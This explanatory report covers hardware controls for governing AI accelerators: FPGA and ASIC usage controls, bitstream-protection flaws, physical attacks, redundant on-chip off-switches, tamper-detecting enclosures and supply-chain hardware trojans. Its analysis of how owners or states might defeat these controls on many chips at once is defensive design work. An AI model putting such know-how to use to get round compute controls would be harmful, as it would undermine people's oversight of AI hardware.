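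FPGAs are also useful for testing a monitoring scheme, even if the final version is an ASIC. Anyone can buy an FPGA and start building, whereas the IAEA notes that ASICs tend to be cost-effective only in large numbers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Who can replace the bitstream

By default, an FPGA accepts any valid configuration. Manufacturers have added two protections for the configuration file, which is called a bitstream. Encryption hides the design from anyone who copies the file, and authentication makes the chip reject a file that doesn't come from the right source.

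*ShEF* (2021), a proposal for protected computing on cloud FPGAs, describes how the two main manufacturers, Xilinx (now part of AMD) and Intel, protect the bitstream. Before deploying the chip, the developer generates a secret encryption key and a key pair for signing, and stores the encryption key and a fingerprint of the public signing key in the FPGA. The developer then encrypts the bitstream, signs it, or does both. When the FPGA loads the bitstream, a built-in security processor checks the signature and decrypts the contents. That processor runs fixed boot code and updatable firmware.

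The chip must store the encryption key. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) lists two options, battery-backed memory and one-time-programmable memory.

Encryption exists mainly to stop competitors from copying a design. A usage control that outsiders are meant to inspect needs much less secrecy, so it would rely mainly on authentication. *ShEF* notes that both manufacturers assume a single developer, who has secure access to the chip before it goes somewhere untrusted. For a usage control, that developer would have to be a regulator or a body that all parties trust, not the chip's owner.

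Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues (2019) argue in *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware* that bitstream protection only concentrates control in whoever holds the key. An FPGA is therefore as exposed to theft and coercion as signed firmware is, even if the key is given to somebody else.

In their alternative, the FPGA generates its own signing key, so nobody else holds it. The chip uses the key to approve one configuration and then rejects all others, so not even the original manufacturer can directly change the circuit. The developer can include a way for the chip to approve later updates under set conditions, or have the chip discard the key so that the configuration can never change. Coughlin and colleagues implemented the system on a commercial Xilinx FPGA and used it to run a password manager and a program for matching contacts.

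This considerably narrows the gap between an FPGA and fixed-function logic. The threat model also fits a usage control better than most do, because it assumes that the manufacturer is honest when it sets up the chip but may later be compromised, coerced or have different priorities. However, it excludes circuit design mistakes and accidental information leaks, for example through the chip's power use. The lock also relies on the FPGA's built-in protection working properly.

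### The record of bitstream protection

Coughlin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the problem was how people managed keys, and that nobody had compromised the protection hardware itself. In April 2020, Ruhr University Bochum announced that researchers had found a flaw that could give attackers complete control of some FPGAs, and that only replacing the chips would remove the risk.

SecurityWeek reported that the flaw affected Xilinx's 7-series and older Virtex-6 families, and that the researchers considered the newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ families safe from it. Xilinx confirmed the vulnerability but didn't seem to agree fully with the researchers' assessment.

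AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) says that, in some set-ups, an attacker could load arbitrary bitstreams onto chips from these newer families without causing an authentication error. AMD recommends a setting that customers write into the chip's fuses, so this time the remedy didn't require new chips.

Researchers continue to find weaknesses in FPGAs. Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* (October 2025) describes one, found with a team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, that could put confidential data at risk.

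Each of these cases affected only particular FPGA families or set-ups, so bitstream protection may still be useful. But the 2020 flaw shows that FPGAs can have permanent mistakes too, because the part that decides which circuits to accept is itself partly fixed silicon. A new bitstream can't repair a flaw in that fixed silicon, and the flaw may let an attacker replace everything that depends on it. Like a hard-wired usage control, an FPGA-based one therefore needs a permanent circuit to be right, and its changeable circuit relies on that permanent one.

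An FPGA can also fail as the security base of a larger system. In May 2019, Cisco (2019) disclosed that an attacker with high-level access to some of its network equipment could alter an FPGA that helps check the equipment's boot software. CERT/CC, a US vulnerability coordination centre, identified this FPGA as Cisco's Trust Anchor and warned that the changes could persist (*Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code*, 2019).

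Cisco could address the problem with software and firmware updates to the affected products, which included routers, switches and firewalls. The case is more worrying for usage controls than for ordinary network security, because the owner of a restricted accelerator already has high-level access and, unlike a company that owns a router, may prefer to leave the flaw in place.

### The efficiency gap

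Programmable circuits are also larger and slower than fixed ones, and they use more power. Every logic block needs memory for its settings, and the wiring needs switches that are unnecessary in an ASIC.

The standard measurement is an old one, from Kuon and Rose's *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007), which compared the same benchmark circuits on an FPGA and as ASICs, both made with 90-nanometre technology. For circuits made only of basic logic, the FPGA version took up about 35 times the area on average. Signals took three to four times as long to travel the slowest path, and switching used about 14 times as much power.

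FPGA makers reduce this gap by building common functions, such as multipliers and memory, into the chip as fixed blocks. In the same study, these blocks cut the average area gap to as little as a factor of 18. The exact ratios will differ for current chips, but the study's figures give a reasonable sense of scale.

The 10,000 blocks in Petrie's hard-wired off-switch would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. If programmable versions needed 35 times as much space, they would take up around 17% of the chip, and they would no longer be permanent.

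### How much traffic an FPGA can watch

The efficiency gap matters when the control has to handle a lot of data. An FPGA is fast enough to check the data leaving a very large data centre, but not all the data moving in and out of a single accelerator's memory.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the traffic from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering users' requests. They assume each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second and the cluster sends every token in its own message of about 200 bytes. The cluster would then send 200 million tokens a second, which is 40 gigabytes a second, or 320 gigabits a second (Gb/s). The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because a real service could put several tokens in each message.

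The gateway would hash this traffic to produce its fingerprints. One hashing circuit on an FPGA can process about 34 Gb/s, so 12 can process about 410 Gb/s. Together they would use roughly 13% of the lookup tables on a mid-range FPGA that costs about $4,000. The 34 Gb/s figure comes from a different FPGA family, and Cankaya and colleagues use it as a guide to the mid-range chip's speed.

If the gateway also hashed incoming traffic, and that traffic were as large as the outgoing traffic, it would need 19 hashing circuits, still only about 20% of the same FPGA. The gateway also has to remove hidden messages from the traffic. Existing devices that do similar work have run at more than 100 Gb/s, so an operator would probably spread the load over several units. Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the gateway, and their Python simulation handled only about 39 Mb/s.

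Traffic inside the data centre is much heavier. Petrie and Aarne give figures for the H100's main connections, and the same hashing circuit allows a rough comparison between them.

| Traffic | Rate | Hashing circuits needed | Mid-range FPGAs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a 100,000-GPU inference cluster | 320 Gb/s | 10 | 0.1 |
| One H100's link to its server and the wider network (PCIe) | 1,024 Gb/s | 31 | 0.3 |
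| One H100's links to neighbouring GPUs (NVLink) | 7,200 Gb/s | 212 | 2.2 |
| One H100's traffic with its own memory | 24,000 Gb/s | 706 | 7.4 |

A single H100 can exchange 75 times as much data with its memory as the whole cluster sends to the outside world. Hashing all of that memory traffic would take more than seven of these FPGAs per GPU, which would cost about $30,000 without a volume discount. This estimate favors the FPGA because it counts only the logic. The data would also have to leave the accelerator's package, pass through the FPGA and return without slowing the memory down.

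Hashing all the memory traffic would be demanding but more manageable with dedicated circuits on the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take the equivalent of about 11% of its computing power, and say dedicated hardware might do it more efficiently. The comparison is loose because encryption and hashing are different operations, but it suggests that a control that must process all the memory traffic belongs on the accelerator.

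A control doesn't always have to process all the traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that checking pseudo-randomly chosen parts of it could provide partial protection at a small fraction of the cost. An FPGA could also monitor a slower signal, such as the accelerator's power use. Both options bring programmable logic closer to the accelerator, but they reveal less of what the accelerator is doing.

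### Where each one fits

Fixed-function logic is the better choice inside an accelerator, where space is scarce and data moves fastest. It suits a control that does one simple, settled job, such as checking a signature or stopping the chip when a licence runs out. It is much less suited to complicated rules, which leave more room for mistakes.

SRAM-based FPGAs fit best at the edge of a data centre, where traffic is light enough for them to handle and operators can add equipment without redesigning the accelerator. They also make sense while engineers are still working out what the control should do. The parties would need to agree on who can approve a new bitstream, as they would with authorised firmware updates, and they would still rely on the FPGA's fixed security circuits.

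Antifuse FPGAs combine an advantage of other FPGAs with one of ASICs. The foundry doesn't need to know the circuit when it makes the chip, and nobody can load a different circuit after the parties have programmed it. This could appeal to rival states that distrust both the foundry and each other. Because the technology lags behind the newest chips, it is more plausible for a small check on a licence or a rule than for monitoring an accelerator's data at full speed.

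## What can someone who holds the chip still do, and how much do physical defences help?

Nobody can load a different circuit into a hard-wired ASIC or a programmed antifuse FPGA. But the owner can still take the chip to a laboratory to observe, disturb or alter it.

Physical attacks fall into four broad classes:

- Reading secrets: the attacker obtains keys or other data that the chip should keep private.
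- Inducing errors: the attacker makes a correct circuit give a wrong answer, so that a check passes when it should fail.
- Altering circuits: the attacker changes the chip itself, so that the control stops working or no longer affects anything.
- Intercepting signals between chips: the attacker reads or changes data on its way from one component to another, without touching either.

Designers can defend fairly well against stolen secrets and intercepted signals. Petrie's hard-wired off-switch stores only a public key, which anyone may read, so it holds no secret to steal. Encryption protects signals between chips. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting all the traffic between an H100 and its neighbouring GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of the H100's computing power. NVIDIA has since announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system that, according to VentureBeat,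 encrypts every data connection across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Induced errors and altered circuits are harder to deal with because the attacker doesn't need to learn anything secret. Petrie and Aarne note that on a device without suitable protection, someone with physical access can sometimes make the start-up signature check accept unsigned firmware. This can happen even when the key is safe and the design is correct, because one wrong result from the circuit during the check is enough.

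It isn't clear whether physical attacks on chips will get easier or harder over time. O'Gara and colleagues report that equipment for imaging and modifying chips is getting cheaper, and that chip makers need it to investigate faulty products. But circuits are getting smaller and sit under more layers of metal, which makes a security feature harder to find and reach.

### Why the cost per chip matters most

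A laboratory that defeats the control on one chip has shown that the control isn't perfect, but the cost of defeating it on the next 10,000 chips matters more for governance.

An attacker pays once to find a method and then pays again for each chip. If finding the method costs *F* and applying it costs *c* per chip, unlocking *n* chips costs *F* + *nc*, or *F*/*n* + *c* for each one. With enough chips, the research cost per chip becomes small and *c* dominates. A control can therefore be useful even if a determined attacker can afford *F*, provided that *c* stays high. (*c* has to include the chips that the attacker ruins along the way.)

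Petrie's main adversary is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, but only $10,000 per chip for 100,000, the scale at which the largest developers train. Time may be a tighter limit than money, because unlocking 10,000 chips in a year would mean finishing about 27 every day while newer accelerators made the chips less valuable.

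Ansari accepts that states with specialised laboratories could alter or reverse-engineer individual chips, but considers doing this to thousands of them economically implausible. Petrie and Aarne are less sure, because they think a state that openly broke an agreement might assign thousands of experts to the problem and set up a systematic process for disabling the controls. Whether that process could scale would depend on its success rate, the equipment available, and the time and money each chip took. They say the cost per device is hard to estimate, so for now the disagreement rests on judgement.

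There is some evidence that physical modification can become an industry when it's simple enough. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. This case shows that demand for AI hardware can support a factory-style operation, so it's risky to assume that physical work is always slow and expensive. But those cards had no serious physical protection against modification, so the case isn't evidence that anyone could mass-produce attacks on a hardened chip.

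Some attacks also produce a result that the attacker can copy. If every chip of a given model uses the same secret key, one expensive but successful laboratory attack reveals the key for all of them, and *c* falls almost to zero. Petrie therefore recommends that any secrets on a chip be unique to it. An attacker could still use a stolen unique key to report false information, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, but the damage is mostly limited to the information that one chip's key can authenticate.

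Making each chip expensive to compromise doesn't help when an attacker needs only one. Petrie and Aarne give the example of stealing sensitive data, such as a model's weights, which might require compromising just one device.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch is designed to make *c* as high as possible by having thousands of small blocks each check for a licence.

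Each block has an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. To top it up, the block generates a random 128-bit number, and the authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. Each operation the block performs then uses one unit of the allowance.

An old licence won't work because it applies to an old number. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches one from any earlier licence at around 1 in 10^25, even after a million chips have run for five years.

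When the allowance runs out, the block stops its piece of essential logic, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right depending on its address. Petrie suggests putting the transistors for this logic right next to those for the security check, so that anyone trying to remove the check risks breaking the logic. If even one part of the chip gives wrong results, the overall computation may be useless.

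The signature check takes up most of each block, and a compact version needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates, so the blocks can be small. At four transistors per gate, the check needs just under 40,000 transistors, and the random number generator adds only about 70. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, which gives the figure of 0.5% of an H100. The share would be smaller on an accelerator with more transistors.

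Petrie argues that this design reverses the usual security rule that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once, because an attacker has to get past block after block without damaging the chip. As an illustration, suppose each attempt on a block has a 99.9% chance of succeeding without damaging the chip. The chance of getting past all 10,000 blocks is then 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If defeating half the blocks were enough, it would be about 1 in 150. Petrie says at one point that an attacker must defeat every block and at another that the attacker must defeat the majority, and this calculation suggests that the difference matters.

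The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all the blocks share a flaw, an attacker may be able to exploit it in every block at once, and having thousands of copies adds little protection. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block. Some would use different signature schemes, including ones designed to resist quantum computers. Others would replace the random number generator with a permanent counter, or rely on a large stored secret instead of cryptography. Each variant has its own weakness. For example, the version without cryptography reveals part of its secret with every licence, so Petrie would issue its licences monthly instead of daily.

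The blocks also have to cover every route through the chip. Work might be able to run without a licence on a route that had none, so Petrie recommends auditing the physical layout to check that each route has several.

Ansari objects that the design spreads its blocks across the chip with no single protective boundary around them. Ansari also argues that 40,000 transistors may be too few, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against physical attacks takes extra space, power and design work.

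The extra space needed for protection seems manageable. If protection made each block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would still take up only 2.5% of an H100. The main design has no secret to leak, so it wouldn't need part of that protection, although the variants that store secrets would. The extra design work may be more of a problem, since engineers would have to fit thousands of larger blocks around circuits carefully arranged for speed.

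Petrie concedes several limits:

- Like other controls built into the accelerator, the blocks would take years to deploy and would need the chip designers' help.
- The blocks take up little space but could complicate the chip's physical layout. A flaw in them could stop legitimate use.
- The chip has to send out its random numbers, which Petrie puts at about 10 kilobytes of data. Sixteen bytes from each of 10,000 blocks would be nearer 160 kilobytes. Either amount could worry the operator of a data centre that is deliberately cut off from outside networks.
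- Other parties could trust the blocks only after a detailed investigation of how the chips were designed and made and how the keys were set up.

Petrie also treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as an "ambitious" threat model, beyond the design's primary one. So far, the design exists only on paper. The redundancy argument is a good reason to build a prototype and attack it, which would measure the cost per chip. The argument alone can't establish that cost.

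### How a secure enclosure detects tampering

Petrie designed the blocks on the assumption that an attacker can reach the chip. A secure enclosure is meant to keep attackers away from the chip, or at least to make any attempt to reach it noticeable. Designers can use both, and Petrie lists enclosures among the measures that could protect the blocks.

The simplest enclosures have seals that show whether the enclosure has been opened. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and note that data centres typically have cameras already. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. Seals and cameras can't stop an attack in progress, so they suit agreements that include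 later inspection of the hardware.

A sensing mesh allows a faster reaction. Designers embed a fine pattern of conductors in the enclosure's walls, and a circuit continually measures the pattern's electrical properties, which change if someone breaks through a wall. Other sensors can watch for unusual voltages, temperatures, radiation or light. Petrie and Aarne suggest having several sensors that can each trigger a response, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one.

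Radio sensing monitors the whole space inside an enclosure. A transmitter fills the space with radio waves, and a receiver checks whether they still reflect in the usual way. The original 2022 proposal assumed that attackers couldn't anticipate how their tampering would affect the signal, but *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might try to manipulate the result. The waves also have to cover the enclosure well, which is harder inside an existing computer than in an empty box.

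Some enclosures can detect damage that happened while the power was off. They use a physically unclonable function (PUF), which turns tiny manufacturing differences in an object, here the enclosure's own mesh, into a secret key. At start-up, the device measures the mesh and calculates the key. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements are different, so the device can't recover the key or decrypt anything encrypted with it.

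A PUF needs no battery, but deriving the key might take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the same circuitry could first derive the key, then monitor the mesh while the device runs and delete the key if anything changes.

Deleting a key after tampering is enough to stop a chip from signing attestations, but it may not stop the owner from using the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne say that to prevent that use, the key would have to protect something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. But the firmware is normally the same on every device. Although each enclosure would have a unique key, an attacker would need only one readable copy of the firmware, perhaps from a dishonest employee at the manufacturer.

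A tamper-responsive enclosure could avoid this problem by permanently disabling the accelerator, which would also limit the attacker's time with a working chip. According to the description of a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, tamper-evident enclosures, secure boot and cryptography have limits against adversaries with unlimited time to work on the hardware. Proposals for disabling the chip range from blowing fuses inside it to physically destroying it. The enclosure has to act before the attacker can disable the response mechanism. A self-destructing chip suits only some uses, since many agreements may need only evidence of tampering.

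A secure product also needs more than good sensors. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, criticises recent research for proposing new ways to detect tampering while rarely discussing implementation errors and the overall security design. An enclosure with an excellent mesh could still fail because of a mistake in the electronics that interpret the mesh's measurements.

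### Cooling, repairs, false alarms and power

Much of the existing protection comes from work on smartcards, microcontrollers and security modules. AI accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce much more heat. Petrie and Aarne put the power of one NVIDIA B200 at up to 1,200 watts. The GPUs in a rack of 72 could therefore produce about 86 kilowatts of heat, all of which has to leave through the security boundary.

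If the boundary lies between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure too, the wall needs holes for air or liquid to pass through. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air holes with metal foam to block any straight path into the enclosure. For liquid cooling, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop outside. They report no tests of either option.

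Repairs are also a problem, because ideally nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. That is about one interruption per accelerator every five years, or about 14 a year for a group of 72. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Many interruptions don't require anyone to replace a part, so these figures probably overstate how often someone would need to open the enclosure.

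| What the enclosure holds | Enclosures to defeat for 10,000 accelerators | Interruptions a year per enclosure, at the Llama 3 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accelerator | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| A tray of 4 | 2,500 | 0.8 |
| A rack of 72 | 139 | 14 |

Larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop, since they don't have to fit so closely around a particular chip. But an attacker who defeats one gets more accelerators, and its larger surface gives them more places to look for a weakness. Operators could leave broken parts in place and include spare accelerators from the start. Petrie and Aarne think this would be simpler in a rack like NVIDIA's, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failed chip complicates data routing.

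False alarms become more serious as a cluster grows. If each accelerator's enclosure produced one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If every alarm destroyed an accelerator, the operator would lose 1% of the cluster each year to false alarms. Locking the chip until somebody investigates would be much cheaper, but the investigator would have to decide whether each alarm was genuine, and the owner has a strong incentive to say that it wasn't.

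Finally, sensors can't detect anything without power. An accelerator may spend weeks in warehouses and lorries before anyone plugs it in, and afterwards the owner controls the electricity supply. Petrie and Aarne propose a battery to keep the sensors running. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that shippers could supply power continuously in transit, as they already do for refrigerated goods. An enclosure with a PUF depends less on continuous power, because it can check for damage when the power returns.

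### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

The closest thing to an official rating for secure enclosures is FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs that store keys and encrypt data. The standard has four levels. For a physical device, the main differences are roughly as follows:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special protection |
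| 2 | Tampering leaves visible evidence |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection on all sides, with secrets erased on any break-in, plus protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures and against induced errors |

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. That count is now out of date because the certificates have changed. *Certificate #4558*, from the US standards agency NIST, rates IBM's 4770-001 module at overall level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, and expires on 21 September 2026. According to *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from the security company Keyfactor, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list on that day. US agencies shouldn't include modules on that list in new purchases, but they can keep using some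 of them in existing systems.

A device doesn't become easier to break into when its certificate expires. But a buyer who wants a current level 4 certificate can't rely on the 2025 count and should check which products have passed under the new version. NIST's list of active certificates had 771 entries in late November 2026, covering modules of all kinds.

The new version is somewhat more relevant to usage controls because, according to Keyfactor, it introduces testing at the higher levels of defences against attacks that don't involve breaking into the module. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a standard for AI hardware could extend levels 3 and 4 with more protection against such attacks and with requirements suited to high-performance chips.

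Even level 4 doesn't certify what a usage control needs. A cryptographic module exists to protect its keys, so erasing them before an attacker can read them is enough. But an accelerator that has erased its keys may still be able to do the work that makes it valuable. NIST also points out that the standard has no requirements for a module's supply chain, so a certified device could still have been swapped or altered before delivery.

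The owner of a cryptographic module normally wants its protection to work, and products are designed on that assumption. Thales' *Tamper Protection*, documentation for a line of commercial security modules, describes how a module locks when it detects tampering and stays locked until the appropriate authority clears the alarm or someone resets the module. This suits a bank protecting its own keys, but the owner of a restricted accelerator couldn't be allowed to clear the alarm.

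### How good are the best enclosures?

Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best secure enclosures are very difficult to get past, but they think states can probably compromise even these. They know of no public break of the IBM and Private Machines devices, though they note that researchers broke an older IBM module.

The lack of public breaks is weaker evidence of security than it might seem, because the manufacturers publish little about how their enclosures work. Petrie and Aarne say that such secrecy is common in hardware security, where attackers have more of an advantage than they do in cryptography. Secrecy may well slow attackers down, but it is a poor fit for flexHEG, which relies on rival parties being able to inspect the design. An enclosure may be easier to defeat once its details are public.

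There is even less evidence about enclosures for AI accelerators. One company developing them is TamperSec. In an undated job notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h says its product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. The company was also looking for engineers to design and prototype its hardware. The notice is good evidence that people are working on the problem, but the claim about the product is the company's own. Cankaya and colleagues, who cite TamperSec in their 2026 paper, expect the main technical challenges for their monitoring gateway at full scale to include physical security and testing by people who try to break it.

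A different approach is to protect the building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that operators could add to existing AI hardware and, in principle, build from off-the-shelf parts. It relies on access controls, guards and inspections to make sure that devices are correctly wired and installed, and doesn't require inspectors to examine the silicon in detail. Because the protected area is a whole facility, cooling and repairs can continue much as before. But the approach works only where the owner lets guards and inspectors in, so it can't be used for a smuggled chip in an unknown location. An off-switch inside such a chip would still work for as long as its physical defences held.

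## How can an inspector know that the chip is the one that was designed?

A secure enclosure protects whatever chip is inside it, even if it's the wrong one. Permanent circuits have the same weakness, because they can't be changed after manufacture, whether or not they match the design. If someone has made a malicious change to a chip, no update can remove it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that such a change can remain effective for the chip's whole working life.

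Ansari considers backdoors added during design, manufacture or packaging a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on finished chips, because one backdoor can spread to an entire production run at almost no extra cost per chip.

There is little public evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in hardware. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, says there are no openly documented cases of someone maliciously planting an exploitable one. He adds that hardware companies are much more secretive than software companies, and that research has shown that such an attack is very possible. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put backdoors in motherboards used by several prominent customers, who strongly denied it. The concern therefore rests mostly on how many people have the opportunity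 to plant a backdoor.

### From design files to data centre

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to disposal. At most of these stages, someone has a chance to alter or replace the chip.

**Design.** Engineers write a description of the chip's logic, and design software turns it into a layout, the layered drawing that the foundry prints. A dishonest engineer could add a trojan, and so could someone who tampered with the software. Matthew Hicks, a hardware security researcher at Virginia Tech, told Semiconductor Engineering that adding a trojan during design is much easier than adding one at the foundry, because design work resembles writing software.

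During integration, designers combine their own work with ready-made blocks that they license for common functions, such as controlling memory. Jason Oberg, co-founder of the security company Cycuity, says there isn't much transparency about how secure these blocks are. A chip company may therefore not know everything in its own chip.

**Manufacture.** Most design companies send their layouts to an outside foundry. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one employee with access to the files, or someone who intercepted them on the way, could alter the design. The foundry would then produce the altered chip as usual, without anyone else there needing to be involved.

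A factory puts the silicon die into a package, sometimes with several smaller dies called chiplets. *AuthenTree* (2025), a proposal for securing such packages, lists counterfeit chiplets, unauthorised replacements and overproduction among the risks.

Rekhi and colleagues call testing critical because altered chips can reach the market unchecked if someone compromises the tests. Even honest tests miss faulty chips. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) finds that, across all types of data-centre compute chip, chips with accidental manufacturing defects escape factory tests at least ten times more often than the industry's targets allow. A trojan designed to stay dormant during tests should be even harder to catch.

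Someone loads secret keys onto the chip, or has the chip generate them, before it goes to the customer. According to *ZTEE*, an article from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

**Disposal.** People often reuse discarded chips in new hardware, so an old chip can return to the market as a new one.

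By the time an accelerator reaches a data centre, any of four things could be wrong with it, and each needs a different check.

| Problem | What has happened | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan | Someone has altered the circuits of an otherwise genuine chip | Reviewing the design and comparing the chip with it |
| Counterfeit | Someone is selling an imitation or recycled chip as genuine | Checking the chip's key and history |
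| Swapped die | The package is right but the silicon inside is wrong | Imaging, or a key that only the genuine die holds |
| Diversion | A genuine chip left the supply chain before anyone added the control | Counting chips and checking production records |

Diversion only matters for controls added after fabrication. The diverted chip's circuits have nothing wrong with them, so examining them wouldn't help, and inspectors would have to follow the chips through the factories. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, covers activities including testing and server assembly.

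### Which suppliers pose the greatest threat?

Suppliers may also collude. Rekhi and colleagues rate the threat of a trojan from 0 to 10, depending on who is involved. The rating is 10 if the designer, the integrator and the manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer, so they consider the designer more dangerous than the manufacturer.

The reasoning is that the designer knows the chip well enough to pick a trigger that almost never occurs in testing, while the manufacturer has to add extra circuitry, which is easier to spot. The scale only ranks the combinations, so a score of 8 doesn't mean an attack is a third more likely or more harmful than one scored 6.

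Dorschel and colleagues' work suggests that the manufacturer is at less of a disadvantage than Rekhi and colleagues assume, though the designer may still be the greater threat. They designed trojans that replaced existing parts of a chip with lookalikes and needed no extra circuitry or wiring. These trojans had no hidden trigger, so anyone who tried to use the forbidden functions would notice that the protection had failed. A stealthier version would need many more changes.

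In an agreement between rival states, one side may have reason to distrust both the chip's designer and its manufacturer. *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a study from the German government agency Cyberagentur, has a chapter on this case. Moving production home doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Hicks points out, a domestic foundry can have spies too. It also reassures only one side, since each country's domestic foundry is foreign to the other.

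*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines threats from design through manufacturing and concludes that no existing countermeasure is sufficient by itself. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the attacks it covers include malicious licensed blocks, swapped dies, and trojans that change the silicon's electrical properties without changing the layout. These attacks cannot be patched after the chip is deployed.

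Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several checks and requiring more assurance for more critical chips. They also suggest neutral organisations to carry out the checks and ways to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets.

Tiered assurance seems sensible when thorough inspection is slow and expensive. It would work best if a few chips monitored a whole data centre, because inspectors could concentrate on those chips. It would help less if every accelerator had its own built-in control, since all of them would then be critical.

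### Checking the design

A chip can match its design exactly and still contain a backdoor that was in the design. Inspectors therefore have to review the design before they compare chips with it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how rival states could share design documents and source code, and go through each design decision with the other side's experts. They would investigate any suspicious choice that nobody could justify, and list any flaws they found to fix in the next generation of chips.

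Publishing everything is harder. Flashbots explains that a chip company can usually publish its own description of the logic, although not the blocks it has licensed. The final layout also depends on the foundry's library of basic circuits, which the foundry normally keeps confidential. The most advanced manufacturing process with an open library is a 130-nanometre one, while the state of the art is around 2 nanometres. (Smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more circuitry into the same space.)

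Making a chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much and make it five to ten times worse in power or speed. These penalties rule out a competitive accelerator but might be tolerable for a small, separate chip that only checks licences.

As a compromise, a foundry could show the confidential files to a few chosen inspectors, who would vouch for the layout. Flashbots considers this better than current practice, but notes that people would have less reason to trust a committee the foundry picked.

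Reviewers with full access can still miss problems. The NSF workshop report says companies may spend 80% of their design effort on verification, yet chips are less likely to work correctly on the first attempt than at any time since 2004. Most of that effort goes into finding unintentional mistakes.

AI may make security reviews cheaper. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys ways to use language models at each stage of a review, from identifying what needs protection to building tests and formal checks. But AI also lets engineers produce designs faster, which gives reviewers more to check.

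Designers can also try to make a finished layout harder to tamper with. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three experts trying to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct way to check a finished chip is to photograph its circuits and compare them with the layout. In a process that destroys the chip, an inspector removes the packaging and some of the silicon, then takes thousands of pictures with an electron microscope.

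The logic in a chip consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits from the foundry's library. Each does something simple, such as outputting 1 only when both its inputs are 1. A trojan might add cells or replace some with others.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well imaging could find such changes. They used four chips that Moos had designed, each from a different manufacturing generation. They couldn't alter finished chips, so they altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. One team made 40 changes, ten per chip, at random positions among about 3.4 million cells in total. Another team then compared images of the chips with the altered files without knowing what had changed or where.

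They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where the method caught only three of the six replaced cells. It also raised 517 false alarms across the four chips, about one for every 6,600 cells. Imaging each chip took between 23 and 53 hours, and the detection software took another two to five.

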